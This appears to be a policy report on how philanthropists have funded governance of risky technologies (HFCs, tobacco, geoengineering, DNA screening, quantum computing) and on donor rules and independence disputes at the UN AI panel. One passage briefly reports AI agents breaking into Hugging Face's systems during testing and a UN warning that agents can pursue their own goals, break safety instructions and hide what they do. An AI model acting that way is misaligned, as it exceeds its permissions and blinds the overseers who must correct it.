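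York University's *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019) reports that global cigarette consumption was already falling before 2003 and that neither method found a significant change in the rate of decline. Adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. China consumed more tobacco in cigarettes than the next 40 countries combined, and its government owns the company that makes nearly all of those cigarettes.

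Hoffman's team tested the convention, not Bloomberg's programme, which began three years later. Many countries passed their tobacco laws later still, and the data end in 2015. IPS's *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment* (2019) argues that ratifying a treaty can't be expected to reduce smoking when governments spend so little on carrying it out. That is a reasonable defence of Bloomberg's approach, since he paid for the work of carrying out the treaty.

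The results still give donors a reason for caution. Smoking fell furthest below the forecast in rich countries, where the programme spent little. Consumption in poorer countries might have risen even more without the programme, but counting new laws can't show whether it would have. Bloomberg's money very probably helped governments adopt the measures, but it is uncertain how much it reduced smoking.

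### What Kigali had that AI talks lack

The Kigali donors made their offer under unusually good conditions. Talks on frontier AI have few of them.

| Condition | HFC talks in 2016 | Frontier AI talks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An existing treaty | The Montreal Protocol, which every UN member had joined | No global treaty; the Council of Europe has an AI convention, but it is mainly about human rights and China is outside it |
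| A defined decision | When each group of countries would freeze and then cut HFCs | No proposed limit or duty is up for a vote |
| A date | October 2016 | The Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, but not to negotiate |
| Substitutes that industry could sell | New refrigerants, some of them under patent | None for a dangerous model; some for security and testing |

The substitutes gave companies a reason to support the amendment. More than 500 companies and organisations called for it, including Honeywell and other makers of refrigerants and air conditioners. An American government laboratory had also found that several substitutes worked as well as existing refrigerants in rooftop air conditioners in extreme heat, which weakened one of the main technical objections from hot countries.

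An AI company that agrees not to release a dangerous model has no equivalent product to sell instead. Narrower rules fit companies' commercial interests better. A company that already protects its model weights well would lose little if its rivals had to do the same, and firms that sell security or testing would gain customers. An agreement on security or testing is therefore more like the Kigali Amendment than a limit on model capabilities is.

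The United States also pushed for the HFC amendment, but it voted against appointing the UN's AI panel. Talks on autonomous weapons already have a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and governments gave the experts there until 2026 to report. However, decisions under that convention require consensus, and it covers weapons rather than the frontier models that companies release to the public.

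Donors cannot yet offer countries $50 million to accept an early AI timetable, because no such timetable exists. The earlier foundation grants that Pera describes are a better model. A donor could pay researchers to develop ways of checking whether a company or country is keeping an agreement, and pay lawyers to draft possible terms. Donors who want to make a Kigali-style pledge later may have only a few weeks to do it, between governments settling on a decision and voting on it.

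## Funding bodies that deal with risks from new technologies

The donors at Kigali had a treaty, a date and a vote to aim at. Philanthropies have occasionally set up bodies where none of these existed, because scientists were developing a technology faster than governments were making rules for it. Three such bodies are the closest precedents for AI. One tried to get governments to oversee technologies for altering the climate, one promotes checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and one works to widen access to quantum computers. There is little evidence on any of the three, and much of it comes from the bodies themselves or their funders.

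### A seven-year campaign on altering the climate

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, usually by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), this could start to lower global temperatures within months, but its effects on rainfall in particular regions are uncertain. One country could therefore change other countries' weather without asking them. Other proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air, which is slower and less controversial. People often call both approaches "geoengineering".

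In 2016 the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation, a family foundation, decided that someone should get governments to address the subject. It approached the Carnegie Council, a New York nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs, and Janos Pasztor, who had recently been the UN's assistant secretary-general for climate change. Pasztor led the resulting Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative (C2G), which launched in February 2017.

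In its second year of supporting C2G, the Rasmussen foundation could not find a co-funder because other foundations thought reflecting sunlight was too controversial. Six funders joined later, once C2G had a track record. According to C2G's final report, *The Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative (2016-2023)* (2023), the Rasmussen foundation gave $6.85 million of the $14.3 million total. The IKEA Foundation gave $3.5 million, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation $1.8 million, the MacArthur Foundation $1 million and the Oak Foundation $0.8 million. Open Society Foundations and the Green Horizons Fund gave the remaining $350,000. C2G ran on about $2 million a year.

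C2G took no position on whether anyone should use these methods, and argued only that governments should agree on how to control them. Its staff, several of whom had worked with Pasztor at the UN, briefed officials, commissioned papers and encouraged governments to raise the subject themselves. Their most ambitious goal was a set of international agreements to prevent anyone from reflecting sunlight until the risks were well enough understood and governments had agreed who would control it. They announced from the beginning that C2G would close, which Pasztor believes made officials trust it more.

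### The resolution that failed in Nairobi

C2G's best opportunity came in March 2019 at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, where every UN member has a seat. Switzerland's climate ambassador had become interested after a C2G presentation the year before. Switzerland and ten other countries, including Mexico, Senegal and Micronesia, proposed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to assess geoengineering and the options for governing it. The resolution would not have limited what any country could do.

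The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked a UN resolution on geoengineering, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019). Supporters reduced the resolution's request to a compilation of existing research and a list of the UN bodies that had already passed resolutions on the subject, but opponents still objected, and Switzerland withdrew it. American negotiators wanted to leave the matter to the UN's climate science panel, which was due to report in 2021 and 2022. Three months earlier, the United States and Saudi Arabia had helped stop governments from formally welcoming that panel's latest report.

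People who were in Nairobi disagree about who was to blame for the resolution's failure. In Corry, Möller and colleagues' *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, a collection of short essays, Olaf Corry and Duncan McLaren describe opponents who rejected every concession. Matthias Honegger recalls that the United States seemed ready to support a shortened text on the last day, but that the European Union would not give up a reference to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious risk is no reason to delay guarding against it. Joshua Horton, also in the collection, thinks a separate resolution on removing carbon dioxide might well have passed.

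The three witnesses agree that opponents feared later restrictions. Saudi Arabia openly objected that treating the two kinds of technology together could lead to undue limits on carbon removal.

A month later, Pasztor (2019) wrote in *Recalibrating our work after the UNEA resolution* that the debate was "too immature" for formal decisions between governments. C2G dropped "geoengineering" from its name. It also withdrew from active diplomacy earlier than planned, because it could have lost its reputation for impartiality by staying involved.

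### What C2G changed

C2G closed on December 31, 2023, as its host, the Carnegie Council, confirms. Schonhardt (2024) reported in *Solar geoengineering proposal withdrawn at UN summit* that two months later Switzerland brought a new proposal on reflecting sunlight to the Assembly and had to withdraw that one too. African governments wanted the text to note their call for a global agreement not to use the technology, while the United States and Saudi Arabia again considered a UN process premature. Hassan and Thompson (2025), who had both worked for C2G, reported in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* that nobody proposed a resolution at the next Assembly, in December 2025.

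The closing date had a drawback, because C2G had just shut down when governments returned to the question it had worked on for seven years. Its staff might not have changed the result, since they had already stepped back from the negotiations. But a donor who wants the trust that a closing date brings could tie the date to a decision, for example by funding the body until six months after a vote.

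C2G claims some influence on policy. It sent a briefing note to a senior official at the European Commission and later heard that the note had helped to get a paragraph on reflecting sunlight into a June 2023 policy paper, which supported talks on a possible international framework. C2G also says its work led the UN Environment Programme to commission an expert review, published in February 2023, which covered part of what the failed resolution had requested. Neither the policy paper nor the review obliges any government to act.

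A single incident may have had more effect on the Mexican government. In late 2022 an American start-up said it had released sulphur particles from a balloon in Mexico, and the government responded by promising to ban such activities.

Consultants from Ian C. Davies Conseil evaluated C2G between 2020 and 2022. They found that it had won a high degree of credibility and become a "go-to resource" on its subject. The Rasmussen foundation commissioned and paid for the evaluation. The findings that C2G reprints concern its access, methods and publications, and include no rule that a government adopted. In a survey sent mainly to C2G's own contacts, 80% of respondents called its information credible and 67% called it impartial. Pasztor accepts that nobody can be sure how much of the later progress was due to C2G, though he thinks most people would agree that things would have gone quite differently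 without it.

C2G's stated goal also became less demanding. While C2G was operating, its website said it would have achieved its mission once governments and intergovernmental bodies had taken the governance of these technologies on board. Its final report describes the mission as bringing the issue to their attention, and declares it complete. C2G achieved only the later version of its mission. As late as November 2026, *Who decides?* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, still reported no agreement on who would decide whether to cool the climate, who would control it or on what terms.

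Of the five levels, C2G clearly reached the output level. The European paper is at most a small step towards a governance outcome. At $2 million a year, C2G was still a cheap way to inform officials from more than 75 governments about a technology that could alter their countries' weather.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and newer benchtop machines let laboratories make their own. Nearly all of this is for ordinary research, but custom DNA could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Suppliers can reduce the risk by screening orders and customers before shipping, and many large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009. But screening costs money, so suppliers that skip it can undercut their competitors.

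The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the charity behind the nuclear fuel bank, proposed a way to make the screening of DNA orders cheaper and more uniform. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* recommended a global system that new companies could join easily. NTI then worked with technical experts on the Common Mechanism, free software that compares an order with known dangerous sequences and flags possible matches. The supplier's staff review flagged orders and decide whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. NTI also planned guidance on checking customers and a version of the software for benchtop DNA synthesis machines.

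NTI planned to open a separate organisation in late 2022 to look after the Common Mechanism. That organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), opened in Geneva in February 2024, more than a year late. It is independent of NTI and relies on philanthropic money.

IBBIS also works on ISO 20688-2, an International Organization for Standardization standard for companies that make synthetic genes. The standard came out in 2024, too soon after IBBIS opened for IBBIS to have had much influence on it. It expects suppliers to screen orders and customers but gives few details of how, according to *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation on IBBIS's work (Peresson, 2025). IBBIS has been writing supplementary guidance to add those details and running international workshops to build agreement on it.

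There doesn't appear to be a public count of the suppliers that use the Common Mechanism, and Peresson says only that uptake of the available tools varies. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). That target suggests the present share is lower.

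### From a voluntary check to an American requirement

On November 5, 2026, the United States made screening compulsory for purchases of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines by federally funded researchers. They will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays a report in the journal Science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in charge, has a lot to do in that time and may not get enough money to do it.

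The new U.S. DNA screening policy is a condition of federal research funding, so it doesn't cover all buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to other buyers and notes that draft legislation already exists.

This is a real governance outcome, but IBBIS deserves little of the credit. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and President Biden ordered stricter screening for federally funded research in October 2023, four months before IBBIS opened. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding requirements, and biosecurity incidents. NTI deserves somewhat more credit than IBBIS because it had argued for screening for years.

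No known law requires the Common Mechanism or names IBBIS. The ISO standard is more likely to enter the rules, but in August 2026 Hopkins was still recommending that American policy align with ISO standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts.

IBBIS has produced tools and may have contributed to a change that other people mostly brought about. Its tools could matter more now, because suppliers that have to screen will need software, and a free version helps small suppliers most. Hopkins also expects foreign suppliers that want American customers to adopt the same checks, which could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. IBBIS had a tool ready before the requirement arrived, much as CEPI had vaccine research under way before COVID-19.

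### Opening up quantum computing

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. They could help chemists design drugs and materials, but only a few companies and governments have advanced machines. The Open Quantum Institute aims to let more people use them. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, came up with the idea for the institute, which opened in March 2024 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for a three-year pilot supported by the bank UBS.

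The institute brings together quantum scientists and UN organisations to work out uses of quantum computing that would help poorer countries, such as finding new antibiotics or detecting leaks in water pipes. It has published descriptions of these uses, run courses and programming competitions, and helped participants get time on companies' quantum computers over the internet. It has made a game that introduces diplomats to the technology. Most of the proposed uses are still at the study stage, so the main benefit so far is that more people know how to work with quantum computers.

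That puts the institute at the third level, output. It has no known governance outcome, and reducing a risk was not its main purpose.

Widening access to quantum computers is easier than restricting it because hardly anyone loses by it. A company that lends time on its machines gets publicity and trains people who may later become customers. Restrictions are harder because some companies lose sales and some countries go without the machines. Governments have still imposed such limits when they wanted to. In 2024, the United States and several of its allies restricted exports of advanced quantum computers for security reasons. An institute that depends on owners' willingness to share their machines can't provide access that those governments have blocked.

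### Whether these bodies came too early

One explanation for C2G's disappointing results is that governments rarely care about a technology before it has caused trouble. C2G's staff met officials who thought solar radiation modification was related to solar power. The United States and Saudi Arabia called a UN decision premature in 2019 and again in 2024, and Pasztor had also come to think the debate was not ready for one.

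However, governments had been adopting decisions about geoengineering under the treaties on biodiversity and on dumping waste at sea since 2008, well before C2G existed. If timing had been the main problem, the second resolution should have done better than the first. By 2024 governments had the UN's expert review, a start-up was selling "cooling credits" for its balloon flights, and American scientists had begun research flights in the stratosphere. The second resolution still failed, and nobody tried to pass another in 2025.

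Waiting may have made agreement harder. Lazard finds that states and companies increasingly treat these technologies as a way to gain a strategic advantage. Britain is spending £56.8 million on a research programme into climate cooling that includes studies of how to govern it. ARIA reports that in two of those studies, politics and strategic competition tended to drive the negotiations more than concern for the climate did, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

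Being early better explains the delay in DNA screening, where 16 years passed between the voluntary American guidance and the first requirement. Growing worry that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to produce helped bring about the requirement. But suppliers had also come to support binding rules by then, so it is hard to say how much was due to time alone. Being early seems to explain why such bodies take years to get results, but it doesn't explain why C2G's resolution failed twice.

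### Technical standards and limits on the powerful

A second explanation is that these bodies can succeed with technical standards and shared tools but not with limits on powerful countries and companies.

| What the body wanted | Who would have had to give something up | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A UN study of geoengineering | Nobody directly, though some governments feared later limits | Withdrawn in 2019; a narrower proposal withdrawn in 2024 |
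| No reflecting of sunlight until the risks were understood and rules agreed | Any country that might want to do it | No agreement |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers, which pay for the checks | An American requirement for federally funded research |
| Wider access to quantum computers | Hardly anyone | Some training and machine time |

This explanation fits the cases better, but the first row is a problem for it. A compilation of existing research is about as technical as a request can be, yet powerful governments blocked it because of what might follow. Governments had the same suspicion about the nuclear fuel bank, and voted for it only after the board had promised that no country would lose its right to enrich uranium. Calling a proposal technical won't protect it if governments expect it to lead to limits they dislike.

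DNA screening succeeded for political and commercial reasons as well as technical ones. The American government wanted it for national security and could impose it on researchers through the grants it already paid them. Suppliers that already screened had a reason to support a rule that made their competitors do the same. Software and standards made such a rule easier to carry out, but they had existed in some form for years before there was one.

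Three bodies are too few to decide between the two explanations, particularly as two of them opened only in 2024. The explanations also overlap, since people usually write standards for a technology only once it is fairly mature. Other bodies may have tried something similar and closed without anyone writing about it.

The DNA case suggests that AI donors could fund tests and security standards that a government could later make a condition of its own spending. The United States could, for example, buy AI systems only from companies that had passed an outside check of how well they protect their model weights. This would probably put less pressure on AI companies than the new policy puts on DNA suppliers, because university laboratories with federal grants are important customers for synthetic DNA, while AI companies sell to businesses and consumers worldwide. None of these three bodies offers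 a successful example for a donor who wants to limit which models companies may build or release.

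## Getting a gift accepted and limiting the donor's influence

Donors could support C2G and IBBIS with ordinary grants because both were private bodies. Gifts to the UN, the WHO or the IAEA have to follow rules that governments wrote, which limit what a donor can ask for in return. Even a gift that follows the rules can give the donor more say over a body's work than its members intended.

### Who decides on a gift

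The UN Secretary-General may accept private money if its purpose fits the organisation's policies and aims. The financial rules of the United Nations (2013) leave most of these decisions to the head of the management department. However, the General Assembly has to approve any gift that would add to the UN's costs. A donated computing centre would probably need the Assembly's approval, since the UN would have to pay for electricity and repairs.

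Under the UN's rules, a gift with no stated purpose gives the organization nothing extra to spend. The UN treats the money as miscellaneous revenue and subtracts it from its members' dues, so a $10 million gift would save the United States about $2.2 million and China about $2 million. Money for a stated purpose goes into a trust fund instead, so a donor who wants to give flexible money should still name a broad purpose, such as the work of the scientific panel.

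UN Geneva checks donors' backgrounds and reserves the right to refuse those whose conduct conflicts with the UN's values, according to its *Why your support matters*. For one fund that takes money from individuals, the United Nations' *Contribute to the Trust Fund* states that an exchange of letters is enough to record a gift.

WHO has more detailed rules. Its constitution lets member governments accept gifts if they approve of the conditions, and they leave routine decisions to the director-general. In 2016 they adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers charities, companies, foundations and universities. Before WHO takes money, its staff check who owns, funds and runs the donor, then assess the risks of the gift. WHO refuses all money from the tobacco and arms industries. It also refuses a company's money for a project in which the company has a direct commercial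 interest, with exceptions for some clinical trials and product development.

Under this framework, WHO treats a foundation as a company unless it is clearly independent of any company. The fund that Anthropic plans to own outright would fail that test. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify, because it controls OpenAI and not vice versa, but nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. WHO's framework doesn't apply to the UN's AI panel, though a cautious UN official would probably ask the same questions.

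Under the IAEA's statute, voluntary contributions go into a general fund, which the board may use only with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a vote. In practice, a gift that would give the agency a new job needs a political decision, as Buffett's did.

### Conditions that UN bodies should refuse

In September 2025 a committee of senior UN managers endorsed the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *UN System-Wide High-level Principles on Donor Conditionality* (2025), a common position on donors' demands. Under these principles, UN organisations should not agree to follow a donor's national laws, let national courts settle disputes, or exclude a member state from work that a gift pays for. They should leave audits and investigations to their own oversight bodies.

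American donors could easily run into these limits. A foundation's standard grant agreement may include a clause applying the law of the foundation's home state, and a donor worried about security may want to keep Chinese scientists out of a project. The UN should refuse both conditions. A donor who insists on either would do better to fund a private body.

The limit on audits is more open to argument. In *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (2025), Miranda Hita, an inspector with the UN's independent oversight unit, concluded that the principle reserves the formal audit for the UN's external auditors but lets organisations accept other checks voluntarily. The European Union, for instance, already verifies spending on the projects it funds. In their 2026 reply, UN organisations warned that relying on other bodies' practices could cause confusion and weaken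 the principle.

A private donor can avoid most of this dispute by asking for access to documents rather than an audit. Miranda Hita considers such access acceptable as long as the donor doesn't use it to give instructions indirectly. The donor should also pay for any additional checks so that the organisation doesn't have to use other contributors' money. Some UN organisations have rejected gifts over excessive conditions, so a donor should raise these points before announcing the gift.

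### How American tax law treats the gift

An American who gives directly to the UN generally gets no income tax deduction, because the deduction covers gifts to charities organised in the United States. Donors who want the deduction usually give to an American public charity, such as the UN Foundation, which can then make a grant to the UN. The charity has to keep real control over the money. If it just forwards a gift that the donor has already assigned to the UN, the donor can lose the deduction.

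From 2026, the deduction can save a donor up to 35 cents per dollar given, or $3.5 million on a $10 million gift. Giving shares that have risen in value also avoids capital gains tax on the increase. But gifts of such shares to a public charity can normally offset no more than 30% of the donor's income in a year, and the donor can carry the excess forward for only five years. An AI company founder with billions in shares and a modest income may therefore use only a small part of the deduction.

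American private foundations can give to the UN more easily than to many other foreign bodies. They normally have to investigate and monitor grants to foreign bodies that aren't equivalent to American public charities, and report on them to the tax authorities. They don't have to do this for international organisations that the president has designated by executive order, as long as the money serves a charitable purpose. Presidents have designated the UN, WHO and the IAEA, but a president can revoke a designation, so a foundation should check before each payment. A new association in Geneva would not have this status, so its American funders would have to do the extra work.

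Anthropic's planned fund doesn't fit either case, because it will be neither a person nor a private foundation. Its advisers would need to settle the tax treatment before it promised money to an international body.

### What the Gates Foundation pays for at WHO

The Gates Foundation gave WHO 640 grants worth $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London identified these among more than 36,000 grants listed on the foundation's website, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. From 2010 to 2023 the foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue, second only to the US government. WHO had to spend the money on activities the foundation had defined, so in effect all of it was earmarked.

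The United States left WHO in January 2026. That probably makes the foundation WHO's largest contributor, or the second largest in years when Germany pays more. A donor can thus become more important without giving more. If a donor supplies 9.5% of a budget and a member that supplied 15% leaves, the donor's share rises to about 11%.

About $3.2 billion of the foundation's money, or 58%, went to polio, according to Air Quality News' *Are donations distracting the World Health Organization from real priorities?*. Relatively little went to other work WHO considers important, such as strengthening health systems and tackling non-communicable diseases like cancer and diabetes. According to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, the researchers conclude that reliance on such grants is skewing WHO's priorities.

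Critics object mainly that nobody elected the foundation. WHO's member governments vote on its priorities, but however they vote, a programme can hire staff only if it has money. Lawrence Gostin, a health law expert at Georgetown University, told Undark (2025) that the foundation "tends to set the global health agenda" for much of WHO's work, which some advocates consider undemocratic. Gostin also pointed out that money for polio can't fill gaps elsewhere, so the foundation is a poor substitute for a government that leaves WHO.

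Air Quality News adds that there were just 12 cases of polio in the world in 2023, but that number covers only the wild virus. Strains descended from the oral vaccine paralysed more than 500 other people that year, and wild cases rose to 99 in 2024. Besides, a nearly successful eradication campaign should produce a low count. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year in the late 1980s, and it would spread again if vaccination stopped too soon.

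The foundation's defenders can also point out that governments chose the goal of eradicating polio, committing WHO to it in 1988, 12 years before the Gates Foundation took its present form. The foundation also didn't pay for most of the work. Polio accounted for about a fifth of WHO's budget in 2016–17, while the foundation's polio grants would have been 5–6% of WHO's revenue if they followed its average pattern. Most of the remaining polio money came from governments and other donors.

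It is harder to say whether the grants took anything away from other programmes. On paper, WHO would have had less money for polio without them and the same amount for diabetes. But the grants may have drawn the limited time of senior staff and health ministries away from other programmes, and governments may have felt less need to raise their own contributions. The Queen Mary study can't settle this because it records where the foundation's money went, not what WHO and its members would have done without it.

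A 2007 dispute about malaria is more worrying. Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, complained in an internal memo that the foundation supported so many leading malaria scientists that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also objected to pressure on WHO to recommend a preventive treatment for infants, because he thought the evidence didn't yet justify it. WHO recommended the treatment about two years later, after an American expert committee reviewed the evidence, so the foundation may have been right about it. But that doesn't answer Kochi's complaint about reviewers, which applies directly to AI safety, where a few funders support much of the research.

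The polio grants reached the fifth level of success because they helped reduce the disease. They clearly changed what WHO spent money on, but there is much less evidence that they changed the goals its members had adopted.

### What research has found about earmarking

The Gates grants are part of a much larger change. Earmarked voluntary contributions from governments, foundations, companies and others now make up about 80% of the money for the UN's development work, according to *Corporate Philanthropy in the UN Development Sector*.

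The political scientist Erin Graham has traced this change through the history of the UN's funding rules. Members decide together how to spend their dues, and a small country has the same vote as a large one. If a donor earmarks a contribution, the donor and the secretariat instead settle its use by contract. Graham argues that governing bodies kept their formal powers while control over the money gradually passed to individual donors. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, likewise finds that tightly earmarked money gives large donors, especially Western ones, disproportionate influence.

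Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) compared several thousand projects at the World Bank and other development organisations by how much of each project's money donors had earmarked. Projects with more earmarked money cost more to supervise and received lower ratings from evaluators. Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to paperwork. If six donors to a fund each want two reports a year, for example, staff have to write 12 reports about the same work.

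Part of the difference may arise because donors earmark money for difficult projects or unstable countries, which would make earmarking look more harmful than it is. A scientific panel also has little in common with a road or an irrigation scheme. The extra paperwork would probably still be a problem for a panel, perhaps a worse one, because a small secretariat has fewer people to do it.

Earmarking may also pull organisations away from rule-making. The Funding Compact, an agreement between UN development organisations and their funders, states that most of these organisations' spending goes to direct services through projects, and attributes this largely to earmarking (United Nations, 2024). This is a concern for donors who want governments to adopt new rules. The compact is not binding. Daugirdas (2021) argues that voluntary contributions have largely escaped formal rules and should be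 subject to them.

Earmarking can still make sense for a safety donor, because most governments at the UN want help with capacity-building and unrestricted money could easily go there. Earmarking for a broad purpose, such as all of a panel's scientific work, gives the donor some control over the subject with far less paperwork than paying for a list of separate projects.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

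The UN's AI panel faced complaints about its funding within days of publishing its first report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objected that the panel had not disclosed the amounts and conditions of its funding or declared its members' interests. They argued that outsiders therefore had no means of checking the panel's independence, but stressed that the omissions were "not evidence of capture".

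They have a good case on the money, because the panel's founding resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public. The missing declarations of interest are also unusual. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and WHO discloses its experts' interests before meetings. The UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

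Tucker and colleagues also argue that influence can come through evidence as well as money. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its own account of what AI can do relies heavily on developers' figures. A gift that paid for independent testing would help with this problem more than any rule about donors.

The critics and their publisher also have connections to the panel or its donors, which they disclosed. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors. These connections show how few people and funders there are in the field, but they don't weaken the argument.

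The UN's answer, given in its *FAQ* before the dispute, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. But the *FAQ* doesn't say that the disclosures will be published, or who decides when a member should leave a discussion.

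The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies. But they couldn't agree on detailed rules, so the founding resolution left the panel's procedures open. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Other designs are stricter. The European Union (2025) wants the experts on its own AI panel to be independent of every AI provider. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise that would allow at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. A complete ban makes a panel easier to trust, but it keeps out people who know how the newest models work.

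On September 25, Ahmed made a more serious allegation in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN doesn't appear to have issued a public statement on the matter, and the single quoted word could mean either that officials accepted that particular members had conflicts, or only that conflicts can arise and the panel has a way to deal with them.

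Ties to a donor don't prove that the donor had influence. Suppose a foundation invested in an AI company and also paid for a panel member's university research. The member would have a reason to please the foundation, and the foundation would have a reason to want the company to do well. The panel should manage this conflict of interest, but the conflict wouldn't show that the member had changed anything in a report. Evidence of that would have to come from drafts, minutes or people who attended the meetings.

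The panel's work counts against the idea that it protects AI companies. Four days before the Byline Times article, it published a brief that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. The brief was about the AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing them. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's warning that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

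A critic could reply that some investors in AI companies also fund safety research and would like the panel to concentrate on loss of control. Tucker and colleagues had already noted that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of its most prominent members, without questioning those members' integrity. A report can criticize a company and still reflect a funder's choice of subject. An AI safety donor should expect this suspicion, because the donor does want the panel to study safety.

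Overlapping roles are hard to avoid in such a small field. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. One of its reasons was that Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British research programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl accepts that each role can be properly run on its own, but finds no sign that anyone checks the roles together.

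### Terms that limit a donor's influence

A donor can offer most protections without waiting for the UN to change its rules. Each has a weakness, and some make the gift less useful for safety.

**Pooled core money.** Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output. The UN panel would then have one trust fund for all its work and write one report for all its donors. But it might spend a safety donor's money on briefs about schools or farming. Pooling also does little to limit the influence of a donor who supplies half the pool, because the staff know they would lose half their funding if that donor left.

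**Published agreements.** UN organisations don't routinely publish their agreements with donors, and Miranda Hita's team had to request copies by questionnaire. The donor can publish the agreement, including the amount, purpose, conditions and payment dates, if both sides agree to this from the start. Publishing invites criticism, and researchers have used the Gates Foundation's own grant list to criticise it. Publishing the agreement also doesn't reveal informal influence, such as a phone call or a manager's guess about what the donor would like to read.

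**Declining a board seat** is simple and easy for outsiders to verify, but it may not do much to limit the donor's influence. The Gates Foundation has a vote at Gavi and none at WHO, yet people still accuse it of setting WHO's agenda. A donor without a seat is also less likely to spot trouble early, and would need regular accounts and independent evaluations to compensate.

**A cap on any donor's share.** If other contributors give *O* and no donor may supply more than a share *c* of the total, the largest gift allowed is

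*c* × *O* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If a donor's share of contributions is capped at 25% and others give $3 million, the donor can give up to $1 million. The cap therefore works like a match, allowing the donor $1 for every $3 from others, and gives the donor a reason to help find other contributors. But if the others cut their giving to $1.5 million, the donor would have to drop to $500,000 just when the body needed more. Averaging the share over several years would soften the drop.

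A cap on each donor's share of the budget can also leave a body dependent on one company. Five founders of the same AI company could each give 20% of the budget without exceeding a 25% cap, but the body would then depend entirely on that company's share price. The cap should therefore count all money from the same company's shares as coming from one donor.

**Recusal rules** require a member to leave any discussion that affects a company or funder to which the member has ties. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee to enforce them. A donor can't impose these rules on the UN panel, but it can publish a list of members whose research it funds and promise not to make them new grants during their terms. However, a strict rule might remove the best-informed people from the most important discussions. A promise of no new grants would also penalise scientists for joining the panel, unless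 other funders supported them instead.

**Several years' notice of exit.** The United States gave WHO a year's notice, which is little time to replace the largest contributor. The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend its money and close by the end of 2045, giving the bodies it supports 20 years to prepare. For an AI body, three years' notice would let the secretariat finish contracts and look for new donors. As with a matched pledge, a donor with AI shares should set aside the money for those years in advance.

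A long notice period can also force the donor to keep funding a body that has stopped doing useful work. An exception for fraud is reasonable, but one for "poor performance" would let the donor threaten to withdraw whenever it disliked a report.

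## Working out a gift for AI safety with numbers

Suppose a donor has $100 million for international AI safety governance. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, roughly estimate that American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The donor could roughly match what those foundations gave for governance and policy over the six years.

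### The Interim International AI Institution

David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, and Anamitra Deb, a managing director at the Omidyar Network, proposed that philanthropists fund an institution without waiting for governments to agree. Its 50 to 60 experts would work full-time in one place for three years, after which it could pass to the UN. Harris and Deb called it "interim" because they accept that it would eventually need a democratic mandate.

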